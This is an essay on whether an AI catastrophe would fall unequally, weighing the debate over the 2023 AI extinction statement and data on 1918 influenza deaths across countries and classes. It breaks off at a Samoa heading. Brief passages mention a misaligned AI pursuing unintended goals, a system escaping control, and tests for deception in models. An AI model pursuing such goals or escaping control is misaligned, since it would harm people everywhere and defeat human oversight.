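# Unequal burdens in past global catastrophes, and what they suggest about who would bear an AI disaster

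## Would an AI catastrophe fall on everyone alike? The dispute and its terms

Many people who build artificial intelligence, and many who study it, warn that it could cause a global disaster. Their best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

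Human extinction has no precedent, but pandemics and nuclear weapons have left a record of whom they harmed. The influenza of 1918 and COVID-19 killed at different rates in different places, and nuclear powers tested many of their bombs on or near other people's islands. Critics of the AI warnings cite this record in response to claims of a danger to all of humanity. They argue that disasters people called universal have fallen mainly on the poor and the colonised, and that an AI disaster might do the same. If they are right, that matters for deciding who should have a say in how much risk AI companies may take, and where protection should go first.

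### Extinction, and everything short of it

Extinction here means the death of every human being. A global catastrophe is a disaster that seriously harms people across much of the world but leaves survivors. Much of the dispute arises because people fail to distinguish the two. In extinction, every group's death rate is 100 per cent. Even then, only the deaths are equal, since a handful of companies may have chosen to run the risk while billions of people had no say in it.

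Those who worry most about AI usually have extinction in mind, or something close to it. They fear a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and they see no reason why it would spare the rich. On forums, they often compare this to a full-scale nuclear war, in which privilege would offer little protection. They tend to grant that today's AI harms, such as biased software in criminal sentencing, fall on the disadvantaged, but say that a takeover would be different. Others on the same forums reply that every transformative technology so far has harmed disadvantaged people most, and that AI has followed the pattern. This argument has some force, but it relies on examples of technologies that some people controlled and used on others, whereas a misaligned AI is by definition one that nobody controls.

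The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. Émile Torres, a philosopher and journalist who is a fierce critic of AI extinction warnings, cites a study in the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* in which about 3 billion people survive a war between the United States and Russia. It is unclear who would survive, and the rich would not necessarily fare better, since their cities would be among the targets. Some of the very rich are preparing in the hope that their wealth would help. In an earlier essay for the magazine Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), Torres quotes the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's estimate that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have bought some "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker. These bunkers might not work, and against an AI able and determined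 to kill everyone, they might do little more than delay death. The claim that privilege would be useless therefore holds up well for extinction, but much less well for a collapse that people survive.

### Torres's charge, and the replies to it

On the day the statement came out, Torres attacked it on Twitter, writing that the elite care about extinction because it would affect them directly. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) quotes the next line, lightly edited: "'Sub-extinction' risks from AI that harm marginalized peoples don't get signatures like this." Torres acknowledged that marginalised groups lose if AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most mental work) kills everybody. But Torres added that they lose too if money pours into preventing hypothetical dystopias while their present problems are neglected.

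Others were making the same charge that month. Hinton, who had just left Google, told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired Gebru, a researcher, after a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, interpreted Hinton's remark in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She argued that present harms do not threaten the existence of a man with millions of dollars, but that a machine that displaced men like him would. In Coding Rights' *Open Letter to News Media and Policy Makers*, a group of technology experts from what they call the global majority also replied to Hinton, rejecting the premise that only wealthy white men get to decide what counts as an existential threat.

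Torres's longer writings emphasize a different motive. The 2021 essay begins with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change is not an existential risk unless there is runaway warming. Torres grants that the cynical explanation may be true, that a man worth about $900 million expects little harm to himself, but prefers to explain the remark by longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", once described the world wars, the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as "mere ripples" in the larger picture. In Torres's view, such thinking gives the wealthy a reason to stop worrying about any disaster that humanity as a whole will survive.

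Torres (2023) offered a third explanation twelve days after the tweets. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* argued that many notable signatories do not mind whether *Homo sapiens* survives, so long as worthy successors, perhaps digital ones, take its place. These explanations do not fit together easily, because someone afraid for their own life would not obviously be content to see the species replaced. The signatories may have included both kinds of people, but Torres gives no evidence on how many there were of each.

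Defenders of the statement can point to its press release, which calls it crucial to address the harms that AI is already doing. Brauner and Chan, two researchers who helped draft the statement and gather signatures, note in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signatories were academics outside industry. They also argue that present harms and extinction risk share causes. One is that an AI system can do something other than what its designers intended. Brauner and Chan, who fear this failure in more powerful systems, give a smaller example from a health system whose algorithm was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending to estimate it. Because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm allocated them too little care. The other shared causes they name are competitive pressure and weak accountability. If they are right,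 some of the same tools, such as outside audits, can help with both problems, though they acknowledge that the work sometimes differs.

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* is the most detailed answer to Torres's account of longtermism. It was posted on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to calculate how to do the most good they can. Its main objection is that Torres quotes selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom calling the breakdown of civilisation "a small misstep for mankind", but in the next line Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both that and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres also emphasises a passage by the philosopher Nick Beckstead on why saving a life in a rich country might matter more than in a poor one. Beckstead qualified it with "other things being equal", and while writing it he was giving thousands of dollars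 to fight global poverty out of a student income of about $20,000 a year. The post concedes that longtermists put fewer resources into climate change than into AI or engineered diseases. It therefore doesn't refute Torres's complaint about priorities, but the accusation of indifference looks much weaker.

We can learn little about a danger from people's motives for warning about it. If elites notice only the dangers that can reach them, their alarm about AI at least suggests that they think an AI disaster could reach them.

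Torres makes a better argument in a 2023 Truthdig article. It grants that we should care if AGI might kill everyone, but argues that nobody has given a believable account of how it would do so, and that the stories on offer (nanofactories producing nerve gas, bacteria that blot out the sun) depend on magic. AI systems have grown far more capable since then. Even if this judgement still holds, it rules out only the death of every last person. An AI disaster that kills many millions and leaves the rest alive needs no magic, and in such a disaster some groups can suffer more than others.

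In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who also criticize the statement, make the case for focusing on present risks without speculating about motives. They argue that existing systems already do much more concentrated harm and will certainly worsen inequality. They ask why anyone would trust us to handle the risks of future AI if we will not do the hard work on the risks we already have.

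### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have a vocabulary that makes the dispute easier to follow. The hazard is the harmful thing itself, such as a virus, a crop failure or fallout. Exposure is how far a group comes into contact with it. Vulnerability is how badly the group fares once exposed, because of poor health, poverty, weak institutions or lack of care. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, brought these terms into the study of human extinction with a short formula:

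Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Nobody can calculate this product, since vulnerability has no unit. But writing risk this way shows that it disappears if any one factor falls to zero, and that you can shrink it by reducing whichever factor is easiest to change. Liu and colleagues thought AI researchers had focused on the hazard, asking when superintelligence might arrive and how to align it with human values. Meanwhile, cyberattacks, propaganda and unemployment might weaken the trust and cooperation that societies need to survive any catastrophe. The United Nations disaster office has since taken a similar approach. According to the newsletter article *What could go wrong?*, its researchers examined 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into global catastrophe when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

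A small-scale example from AI illustrates hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, reports that translation systems have translated antibiotics as insecticides in languages that developers neglect. The mistranslation is the hazard. A clinic is exposed if its patients get their instructions through the software, and vulnerable if nobody there can catch the mistake. An English speaker may use the same model every day without encountering the error.

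Liz Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes a model's capabilities, such as deceiving people or assisting a biological attack, from its effects when people use it in a particular place. A model can pass every laboratory test and still do damage where courts, regulators, the press or the electricity supply are too weak for a warning to lead to a remedy. She also cites a preliminary report that a UN scientific panel presented in Geneva in July 2026. The panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, many of them former colonies. It attributed this to structural vulnerability, limited domestic AI infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology.

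That is good, recent evidence about vulnerability, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe. Orembo's own examples, such as credit scoring that shuts out informal workers or welfare decisions that nobody can appeal, are grave but far smaller than a pandemic. She also calls the worries about powerful models legitimate.

Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale go much further in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They argue that whether a risk is existential depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as on the nature of the threat. In their view, populations in the Global South therefore already face risks from AI equal in size and moral weight to the ones that Bostrom and others predict. Their examples are military, economic and environmental: partly autonomous weapons that northern states build and use in the Middle East and Africa, chatbots that could replace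 call-centre workers in the Philippines, and the mining and electronic waste that AI brings with it. They also apply one of Bostrom's own categories of existential outcome, a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. They say that a world that escapes rogue superintelligence in a way that causes ecological collapse and mass misery in the South should fit that description.

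Their evidence is uneven. The 2012 study they cite on civilian deaths concerned drones, which people flew by remote control, so it is weak evidence about autonomous systems. The call-centre figures show automated systems rising from under 10 per cent of use before COVID-19 to nearly 25 and perhaps 35 per cent by the end of 2021, but they mix a count with a forecast and don't measure job losses. The main objection, though, is to the term itself. Mass unemployment in Manila would be a calamity, but most people there would survive it. If the same term covers both that and human extinction, it is no longer much help in deciding what to do first.

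Most of Singh and Vale's argument would hold without the word. A shock that a rich country absorbs with savings and insurance can ruin a country that has neither, and a hazard far too small to end humanity can still destroy a particular community.

### The lesson from climate change

Natalie Jones makes the most careful version of the case in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023), arguing from climate change. She reports that the United States produced about 25 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22 per cent, and India, Africa and South America around 3 per cent each. The countries that emitted least are generally the most vulnerable and the least able to adapt. Jones complains that writers on catastrophic risk nevertheless describe warming as something that everyone does to everyone. She includes Liu, Lauta and Maas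 in this criticism, since they brought vulnerability into the field but did not ask who was vulnerable.

Jones argues that the omission leads to bad policy as well as unfairness. If climate change is only a failure of coordination, the remedy is for all countries to cut emissions. Once you consider who caused it and who suffers, you see that debt, patents and the rules that protect foreign investors are obstacles too. Rich governments spent decades treating fairness as a distraction, and poorer ones refused to sign up on those terms, which delayed everyone. She wants the same study of nuclear, biological, volcanic and AI risk before governments become fixed in their positions. On AI, this may have begun. Orembo reports that at the Geneva meeting, Pakistan's delegate observed that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and South Africa's delegate demanded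 frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries.

The analogy is limited because greenhouse gases do much of their damage slowly and far from their source, so emitters can carry on fairly comfortably. Some AI harms work like that, but a system that escapes control would do so first in the laboratories and networks of rich countries. Jones has shown that unequal harm can be central to a global risk, but not that it is central to AI risk. She doesn't claim to have shown this, and calls for research on it.

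Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, who also write about climate, ask whose world is ending. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, reports their view that talk of the end of the world often expresses the particular fears of prosperous people in the Global North while claiming to speak for all. Some people believe the end has already happened: in *The End of the World, for Whom?* a climate campaigner describes a family and colleagues who grew up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds". Davidson defends apocalyptic warnings from oppressed people, because they can make their situation clear and open up new political possibilities, and he rejects those from the powerful. A warning signed by company heads would seem to fail his test. But the test concerns a warning's political effects, and who gives the warning does not change how deadly a virus or a rogue machine would be.

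These arguments may be a reason to worry more about catastrophic AI risk, and none is a reason to worry less. If Torres is right that powerful people act on the dangers that can reach them and neglect the others, they would fail to prepare for an AI disaster that killed tens of millions, most of them in poor countries, and the case for outside pressure would be stronger. Vulnerability also raises the death toll. An estimate of worldwide deaths from an AI-designed virus will be too low if it assumes that every country has hospitals like those in Boston or Zurich.

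The critics can still object that money spent on preventing extinction may do nothing for the people most vulnerable in a lesser disaster. Whether it helps them depends on what the money buys. Laboratory tests for deception in AI models do little for a clinic with no oxygen, while disease surveillance might help everyone. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, wants governments to address both kinds of risk through bodies such as the United Nations and the Non-Aligned Movement, where the countries of the Global South have seats.

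### How to measure an unequal burden

To judge whether a disaster fell unequally, you need a count of the dead and a count of the population they came from. Researchers often count the dead using excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be expected without the disaster. This includes people whom official tolls miss, such as an influenza victim whose doctor recorded the cause as pneumonia, or a villager who died without a death certificate. To compare groups, researchers use the mortality ratio, one group's death rate divided by another's.

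A hypothetical country has a million people, 800,000 of them poor and 200,000 rich. In an ordinary year 8,000 of the poor and 2,000 of the rich die. In the year of a disaster those numbers double to 16,000 and 4,000, so excess mortality is 8,000 among the poor and 2,000 among the rich. Four in five of the excess deaths are among the poor, which matches their share of the population. Each group has lost an extra 1 per cent of its members, and the mortality ratio is 1. If the country were instead half poor and half rich, the same excess deaths would be 1.6 per cent of the poor and 0.4 per cent of the rich, and the ratio would be 4. The poor account for 80 per cent of excess deaths in both cases, so that share alone does not show whether the disaster put them at greater risk than the rich.

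In general, if a group makes up a share *p* of the population and a share *d* of the excess deaths, its mortality ratio against everyone else is:

(*d* ÷ *p*) ÷ ((1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

A group's share of the deaths depends on its size as well as its members' risk of dying. Most people live in the Global South, so if a disaster killed at the same rate everywhere, most of the victims would still be there. A minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population and 15 per cent of the dead may seem a small part of the death toll, yet its members died at about 3.4 times the rate of everyone else.

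The same check works for measures other than deaths, such as emissions. India's 3 per cent share of historical emissions means more given that India has about four times as many people as the United States. Jones also reports that from 1990 to 2015 the richest tenth of humanity produced 52 per cent of emissions and the poorest half 7 per cent, so the richest tenth emitted roughly 37 times as much per person.

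A mortality ratio has to be read alongside the death rates behind it, since a ratio of 4 can mean four deaths per 10,000 against one, or 40 per cent against 10. Age differences can also make the ratio misleading. Most diseases kill old people more readily, so a rich country with many pensioners may have a higher death rate than a young, poor one even if people of any given age are safer in the rich country. When nearly everyone in both groups dies, the mortality ratio is close to 1 even if one group is several times as likely to survive, so the survival ratio, one group's survival rate divided by the other's, is more informative.

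## The 1918 influenza across countries and social classes

The influenza pandemic of 1918 came in three main waves: a fairly mild one in the spring and summer, a very deadly one that autumn, and another early in 1919. It infected about a third of the world's people. Estimates of the death toll vary from 20 million to 100 million, partly because many of the worst-hit places kept poor records. The cause was a new strain of influenza A to which few people were immune, and doctors had no effective vaccine or drug against it.

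For a long time, historians described the 1918 influenza as affecting all classes equally. Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg (2021), in *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, trace this view to social histories published between 1970 and 1990, which argued that the virus spread so easily that everybody suffered alike. Part of their evidence was a list of famous patients, including the King of Spain, who fell ill, and Prince Erik of Sweden, who died at 29. Such cases show that royalty could catch the virus, but not how their risk compared with other people's, since an occasional prince would die even if princes faced a tenth of a dockworker's risk. The historians also had death totals for whole populations, but they mostly described them and did not try to separate the effect of class from that of age or place.

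The idea has persisted. *Environments, Behaviors, and Inequalities*, a comparison of 1918 with COVID-19, still describes the earlier pandemic as affecting the youngest and wealthiest people "without any boundaries". But Edgar Sydenstricker had published contrary evidence in 1931, from a door-to-door survey of white households in nine American cities. The interviewers had judged by eye whether each family was well-to-do, moderate, poor or very poor. People in the poorer families had fallen ill and died more often. From the mid-2000s, researchers with better statistical methods began to find the same pattern elsewhere.

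### Income and death rates between countries

Murray, Lopez, Chin and colleagues (2006) made the widest comparison in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, which aimed to estimate how many people a similar virus would kill in the modern world. They used records from 1915 to 1923 for places that had registered deaths reliably. These were 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces, according to *Study* (2006), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They calculated excess mortality for each place, then used regression to see how it varied with income per head and distance from the equator.

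Excess death rates varied more than 30-fold, from 0.25 per cent of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8 per cent in the Central Provinces and Berar, in the middle of India. Income accounted for about half of the variation. A place with 10 per cent more income had a death rate 9 to 10 per cent lower, so a place twice as rich as another lost roughly half as large a share of its population. Latitude made no significant difference, so Murray and colleagues left it out of their projection. The rest of the variation had other causes, including government decisions such as the quarantine that spared only one part of Samoa.

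Murray and colleagues applied this relationship to the incomes and populations of 2004. They estimated that a similar pandemic would kill 62 million people, with a plausible range of 51 to 81 million, and that 96 per cent of the deaths would occur in the developing world. South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would each have close to 30 per cent of all deaths.

Much of that 96 per cent is simply a matter of where people live. The countries that the World Bank classed as high-income held about 16 per cent of the world's population in 2004, so the rest of the world would have suffered 84 per cent of the deaths even if the virus had killed at the same rate everywhere. Putting both shares into the formula for the mortality ratio gives:

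(0.96 ÷ 0.84) ÷ (0.04 ÷ 0.16) ≈ 4.6

On this projection, a person in a developing country would be about 4.6 times as likely to die as a person in a rich one. Grouping Eastern Europe and Central Asia with the rich countries lowers the ratio to about 3.5, because the region had about 7 per cent of the world's people and 4 per cent of the projected deaths.

About three-quarters of the 62 million projected deaths are due to the higher death rates of poorer countries. Rich countries account for 4 per cent of the total, or about 2.5 million deaths. If people everywhere died at the same rate as in those countries, the pandemic would kill between 15 and 16 million.

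These figures come from a model that predicts deaths from income alone, so it is bound to put the deaths where incomes are low. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, wrote a commentary published alongside the study, and his main doubt, according to CIDRAP, was about projecting the 1918 pattern forward. The regression compares richer and poorer places during the same pandemic. To apply it to the present, Murray and colleagues had to assume that becoming richer over the next 86 years protected a country as much as being richer had in 1918. This implied that people in the developed world would now die at a third of the 1918 rate, which Ferguson called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". For the United States, the model predicted 297,000 deaths, less than a sixth of the government's own estimate of 1.9 million.

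Ferguson's doubt also affects the estimated gap between rich and poor countries. Tripling the rich countries' deaths to undo the supposed improvement, while leaving the poor countries' deaths unchanged, would reduce the ratio from 4.6 to about 1.5. This is too crude to be a serious estimate, because poorer countries had also grown richer since 1918 and their figure relies partly on the same optimistic assumption. Ferguson also pointed out that 35 million people, most of them in Africa, were living with HIV, which did not exist in 1918 and could increase deaths. Still, the size of the modern gap depends heavily on an assumption that nobody has been able to test.

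Michael Osterholm, who directs the Minnesota centre, went further and disputed that poor countries would bear nearly all of the burden. Rich economies rely on goods arriving just in time, their hospitals have almost no spare beds, and by his account manufacturers made about 80 per cent of pharmaceutical products offshore. People who know how to grow their own food might cope better with a breakdown in trade. This is a fair point about disruption, but it is hard to see how it would reverse the gap in deaths from the virus itself, since poor countries would also lose imported medicines and have fewer to begin with. Antibiotics, which no hospital had in 1918, may even have widened the gap. D'Adamo, Schnake-Mahl and colleagues (2022), in *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics*, note that a large proportion of the 1918 deaths involved bacterial infections that followed the influenza,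 and well-supplied hospitals can now treat such infections.

The historical part of the study is more reliable, but it has one large gap. Murray and colleagues required good death registration, which excluded most of Africa and much of Asia, though some records survive from those regions. *Impact of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Coastal Kenya* gives 4,593 reported deaths among 181,199 people in five districts over four months, or about 2.5 per cent of the population. That rate is ten times Wisconsin's, and it excludes any deaths not reported to the colonial authorities. It fits the pattern, but it covers only one stretch of coast and can't be generalised to all of Africa.

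### India

India lost more people than any other country. The usual estimates range from 10 to 20 million. For the provinces under direct British rule, *The evolution of pandemic influenza* gives 13.8 million deaths, while *Birth Patterns in the Aftermath of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in India* gives 18 million.

The virus arrived when food was already short. According to Gateway House, a foreign-policy institute in Mumbai, grain exports for the First World War and trouble with imports worsened the shortage, which left the poor more susceptible and drove hungry migrants into the cities. The Bombay Presidency, the large western province that included the city of Bombay, had nearly 1.1 million more deaths between June and December 1918 than in the same months of an average year.

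This makes the Indian figures hard to interpret. Sekher (2021) reports that officials attributed 56.8 deaths per 1,000 people to influenza in the Central Provinces and Berar, while Murray and colleagues put excess mortality there at 78 per 1,000. Some of the difference must be influenza deaths that officials missed. But excess mortality also includes deaths from hunger and from other diseases that hunger made worse. Some of the apparent effect of income on influenza deaths may therefore be the effect of a bad harvest and a war on very poor people. This matters quite a lot for predicting what influenza alone would do, but hardly at all for the question of who bore the disaster.

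Poverty also does not explain why death rates differed so much between Indian provinces. Sekher gives rates of 40 to 57 per 1,000 in Delhi, Bombay, Punjab and their neighbours, but only 22.9 in the United Provinces in the north and 19 in the small southern province of Coorg. One possible reason is that the disease changed. *The evolution of pandemic influenza* found that the epidemic slowed and became less deadly as it crossed the country, so provinces it reached late may have had lower death rates whatever their people earned.

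Neither problem affects comparisons within a single city, where everyone faced the same virus in the same weeks. In Bombay, according to the Institute for Competitiveness' *An unwanted shipment the Indian experience of the 1918 Spanish flu*, the second wave killed just over 61 of every 1,000 low-caste Hindus, compared with 18.9 per 1,000 other Hindus and 8.3 per 1,000 Europeans. Many low-caste Hindus worked as sweepers and scavengers, which exposed them to infection. These rates are not adjusted for age, but the Europeans in a colonial port were probably mostly working-age adults, the group this virus killed most readily elsewhere, so adjusting for age might well widen the gap.

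Women suffered more than men. In the Bombay Presidency, 79 of every 1,000 women aged 20 to 40 died, compared with 62 of every 1,000 men the same age. The Institute for Competitiveness suggests that women ate less when a household ran short of food, which would have made them more vulnerable, and that they did most of the nursing, which would have made them more exposed.

### Rich and poor in the same city

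In Europe and North America, the gaps between classes were much smaller than in Bombay. A review by D'Adamo and colleagues gives several examples. In what is now Oslo, the most deprived class died at a rate 49 per cent higher than the most advantaged. American cities with the most illiterate residents had about 21 more excess deaths per 10,000 people than those with the fewest. Death rates did not always rise steadily down the social scale. In a Swedish study by Bengtsson (which the review mistakenly places in Norway), excess mortality was highest among low-skilled workers, not the unskilled workers below them. In Chicago, *Lessons (Not) Learned* found the highest death rates near industrial areas, whether the neighbourhood was white, immigrant or Black.

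Mamelund and colleagues tried to combine all such findings into a single number. They searched six databases for studies of the last five influenza pandemics and ended up with 44, nine about 1918 and 35 about the much milder pandemic of 2009. In 35 of the 44 studies, they found 46 estimates that compared people of the lowest social standing with people of the highest. The average odds ratio was 1.4, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 1.7.

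The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. When the event is rare, as death is in most epidemics, the odds ratio is nearly equal to the ratio of the rates, but it is larger when the event is common. For example, if 48 per cent of the poor and 40 per cent of the rich catch influenza, the ratio of the rates is 1.2 but the odds ratio is about 1.4. The 46 estimates cover infection, hospital treatment and death, so their average cannot be read as a mortality ratio.

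The estimates also vary widely around the average. Mamelund and colleagues calculated that 92 per cent of this variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. About half of the true values probably lie between 1.1 and 1.9, which leaves about a quarter below 1.1, where the gap is small or even reversed. The researchers had expected inequality to grow with the severity of the outcome, because richer people can buy care, but the data did not support this. Among patients already in hospital, social standing made no clear difference to who died or needed intensive care.

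Only seven of the 46 estimates concern 1918, and their average was also 1.4. Apart from Murray and colleagues' comparison between countries, the studies behind them cover only Norway, the United States and New Zealand, and the search found no study that used data from Africa. Of the nine studies of 1918, six found that people of lower standing fared worse, at least on some measures, and three found no link. Two of those three followed New Zealand servicemen, including the men on a troopship where 77 of 1,217 people died. Those on board had held very different jobs, but they breathed the same air and saw the same doctors, so we would expect the class gap to disappear there if crowded homes and poor food cause it.

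None of the six studies that found a gap accounted for earlier illness. Mamelund and colleagues concede that tuberculosis, for example, might explain some or all of the gap. Even then, poverty would have contributed to the deaths if it gave people tuberculosis and tuberculosis made their influenza fatal.

The timing of infection mattered too. In Bergen, Norway, nurses went door to door asking who had been ill and when. Mamelund (2018), in *1918 pandemic morbidity*, analyzed their survey of 10,633 people, about an eighth of the city, using the number of rooms in a family's apartment as a sign of its wealth.

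| Size of apartment | Ill, July to September 1918 | Ill, October to December 1918 | Ill at any time up to March 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 room | 26.9% | 15.2% | 45.4% |
| 2 rooms | 31.3% | 17.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 rooms | 20.4% | 17.8% | 42.9% |
| 4 rooms or more | 20.2% | 19.6% | 43.0% |

The summer wave mainly affected people in small apartments, while the autumn wave affected those in large apartments slightly more, although the autumn percentages leave out most of those who had already been ill. Mamelund suggests that better-off families were away on holiday during the summer and came back without the immunity their poorer neighbours had acquired. By the end, the difference between small and large apartments was only about four percentage points, so the totals alone don't show that the rich and the poor caught the disease at different times.

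The autumn wave was the deadliest, so earlier infection may have given the poor of Bergen some protection. The sample contained only 72 deaths, too few to show whether this saved lives. By Mamelund's calculation, the autumn gap between rich and poor could be due to chance. A simple test on the published counts makes chance look less likely, but it treats each person's infection as independent, and people living with an infectious relative were more likely to catch the disease. In Sydenstricker's nine American cities, the poor were sicker than the rich even in the autumn. Some of those cities may have had no summer wave, or Bergen may have been unusual.

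### Black Americans in the autumn of 1918

*Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States* (Økland and Mamelund, 2019) reviewed 13 studies from the army, a life insurer, household surveys and official records, and found that Black Americans died at a lower rate than white Americans at the height of the pandemic. Of all the evidence, this is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that pandemics always hit disadvantaged people hardest. Around 1900, Black Americans died of pneumonia and tuberculosis at two to three times the rate of white Americans. *Environments, Behaviors, and Inequalities* recounts that the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois rejected the idea of racial susceptibility and attributed the difference to social conditions, which still existed in 1918.

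Household surveys in autumn 1918 found that about 25 per cent of white people and about 13 per cent of Black people had fallen ill with influenza. Black patients were more likely to die, with a death rate of 1 to 3 per cent depending on the place, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for white patients. Multiplying the midpoint of each range by the share who fell ill gives about 3.8 deaths per 1,000 white people and 2.6 per 1,000 Black people, so the lower rate of illness among Black people outweighed their higher risk of dying once ill.

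In the insurer's records, Black policyholders had this advantage only between the ages of 20 and about 50, and only in October and November. Among policyholders aged 25 to 29, excess mortality was nearly twice as high for white people as for Black people. Black children under 15 died at higher rates than white children even in those two months, and by December Black policyholders of every age were again dying at higher rates than white ones.

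Whether Black Americans "did better" also depends on whether you compare death rates or their increase over normal years. In 13 of 14 cities that one economist examined, all but one of them in the South or on its borders, Black residents died of influenza at higher rates than white residents in 1918 as a whole, just as they had in 1915. But deaths rose more steeply among white people. In a group of southern and border cities and states, influenza and pneumonia deaths in the last four months of 1918 were 10 to 18 times the 1915 level among white people and 5 to 11 times among Black people. A group with high death rates in normal years can therefore appear to fare well in a catastrophe when the measure is excess mortality.

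Alfred Crosby, a historian of the pandemic, thought that Black people were more likely to have caught the mild wave earlier in the year and become immune, much as the poor of Bergen may have done. Figures from an army camp in Arkansas offer some support. In one segregated colony of Black soldiers, 43.6 per cent of the recent recruits caught influenza, but only 7.6 per cent of the men who had been there since before 20 August. But most Black Americans lived in the South, where Økland and Mamelund found no sign that the early wave was especially strong. And army hospitals had already admitted Black soldiers for influenza at half the white rate in 1917, before the pandemic began.

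Segregation may have kept the virus away from some Black soldiers, who often lived in tents and in smaller units while white soldiers shared barracks. Poor records are another possible explanation. In 1917, army hospitals admitted few Black soldiers for influenza but admitted them for lobar pneumonia, a far more serious illness, at almost five times the white rate. If doctors tended to overlook milder cases among Black soldiers, illness would look rarer and deadlier than it was. That would not explain the insurer's death figures, but those underrepresent the poorest Black families, who were the least likely to hold a policy. Most southern states were also outside the national system for registering deaths. Given this evidence, Økland and Mamelund are right to leave the cause open.

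### Were the young adults who died healthy?

Influenza normally kills the very old and the very young. In 1918, people aged 15 to 34 died of influenza and pneumonia at more than 20 times their usual rate. These deaths contributed greatly to the pandemic's reputation for killing indiscriminately. A doctor at the naval hospital in Philadelphia wrote that most of his patients were in their early twenties and "in unusually good physical condition". If the virus killed healthy people as easily as frail ones, good food and housing might have offered little protection.

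Wissler and DeWitte (2023), in *Frailty and survival in the 1918 influenza pandemic*, tested this on skeletons. The surface of the shin bone responds to infection, injury and other stress by growing new bone, which is rough while the problem lasts and becomes smooth as it heals. The researchers examined the skeletons of 369 adults from a museum collection in Cleveland, Ohio. Of these adults, 288 had died between 1910 and August 1918, and 81 in the seven months when the pandemic was in the city. The risk of dying in the pandemic was 2.76 times as high for people with active lesions, where the new bone was still rough, as for people whose lesions were partly healed.

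This evidence is weak. The margin of error runs from 0.94 to 8.08, which includes no difference, and the result counts as significant only because Wissler and DeWitte chose a looser standard than usual. Just five of the pandemic victims in the collection had active lesions. The collection also includes no survivors, so the study compares people who died in the pandemic with people who had died earlier.

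Another difficulty is that Wissler and DeWitte left out skeletons with no lesions, since an unmarked bone may belong to a robust person or to a frail one who died before the bone could react. These make up 31 per cent of the skeletons of people who died before the pandemic and 41 per cent of those who died during it. If most of them belonged to healthy people, the doctors were partly right. Wissler and DeWitte themselves think the pandemic raised the risk for everyone and killed more healthy people than an ordinary year would, but was still more dangerous to the frail.

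We can also learn little about class from the collection, because most of the people in it were poor and nobody had claimed their bodies. At best, it can reveal differences among the poor of one city. There is better evidence from Norway that earlier ill health mattered. Jessica Dimka and Mamelund found that people there with active tuberculosis, or with physical or intellectual disabilities, were significantly more likely to die from the influenza. Tuberculosis spread most easily in crowded housing, so a young man who seemed healthy to his doctor in 1918 might already have caught it at home.

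## Samoa in 1918: two governments, two death tolls

Poverty and earlier illness made influenza deadlier for the people it reached, but an island's government had some chance of keeping the virus out. In the Samoan islands of the South Pacific, one government kept it out and its neighbour did not. Germany, Britain and the United States had settled their rival claims to the islands in 1899 without consulting the Samoans. The United States took the small eastern group for its harbour at Pago Pago and put the navy in charge. Germany took the larger western islands, which New Zealand troops occupied in 1914, at the start of the First World War.

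Western Samoa and American Samoa lie about 50 km apart. In 1918 their people shared a religion and a culture, sailed back and forth for births and funerals, and often married across the border. In November and December of that year, influenza killed about a fifth of Western Samoa's people and nobody in American Samoa. This is close to a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers expose one of two similar groups to a hazard. McLane (2013), in *Paradise Locked*, finds nothing in the eastern islanders' bodies, diet, religion or climate that could have protected them. He attributes the difference to how each colony's government worked.

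### The Talune at Apia

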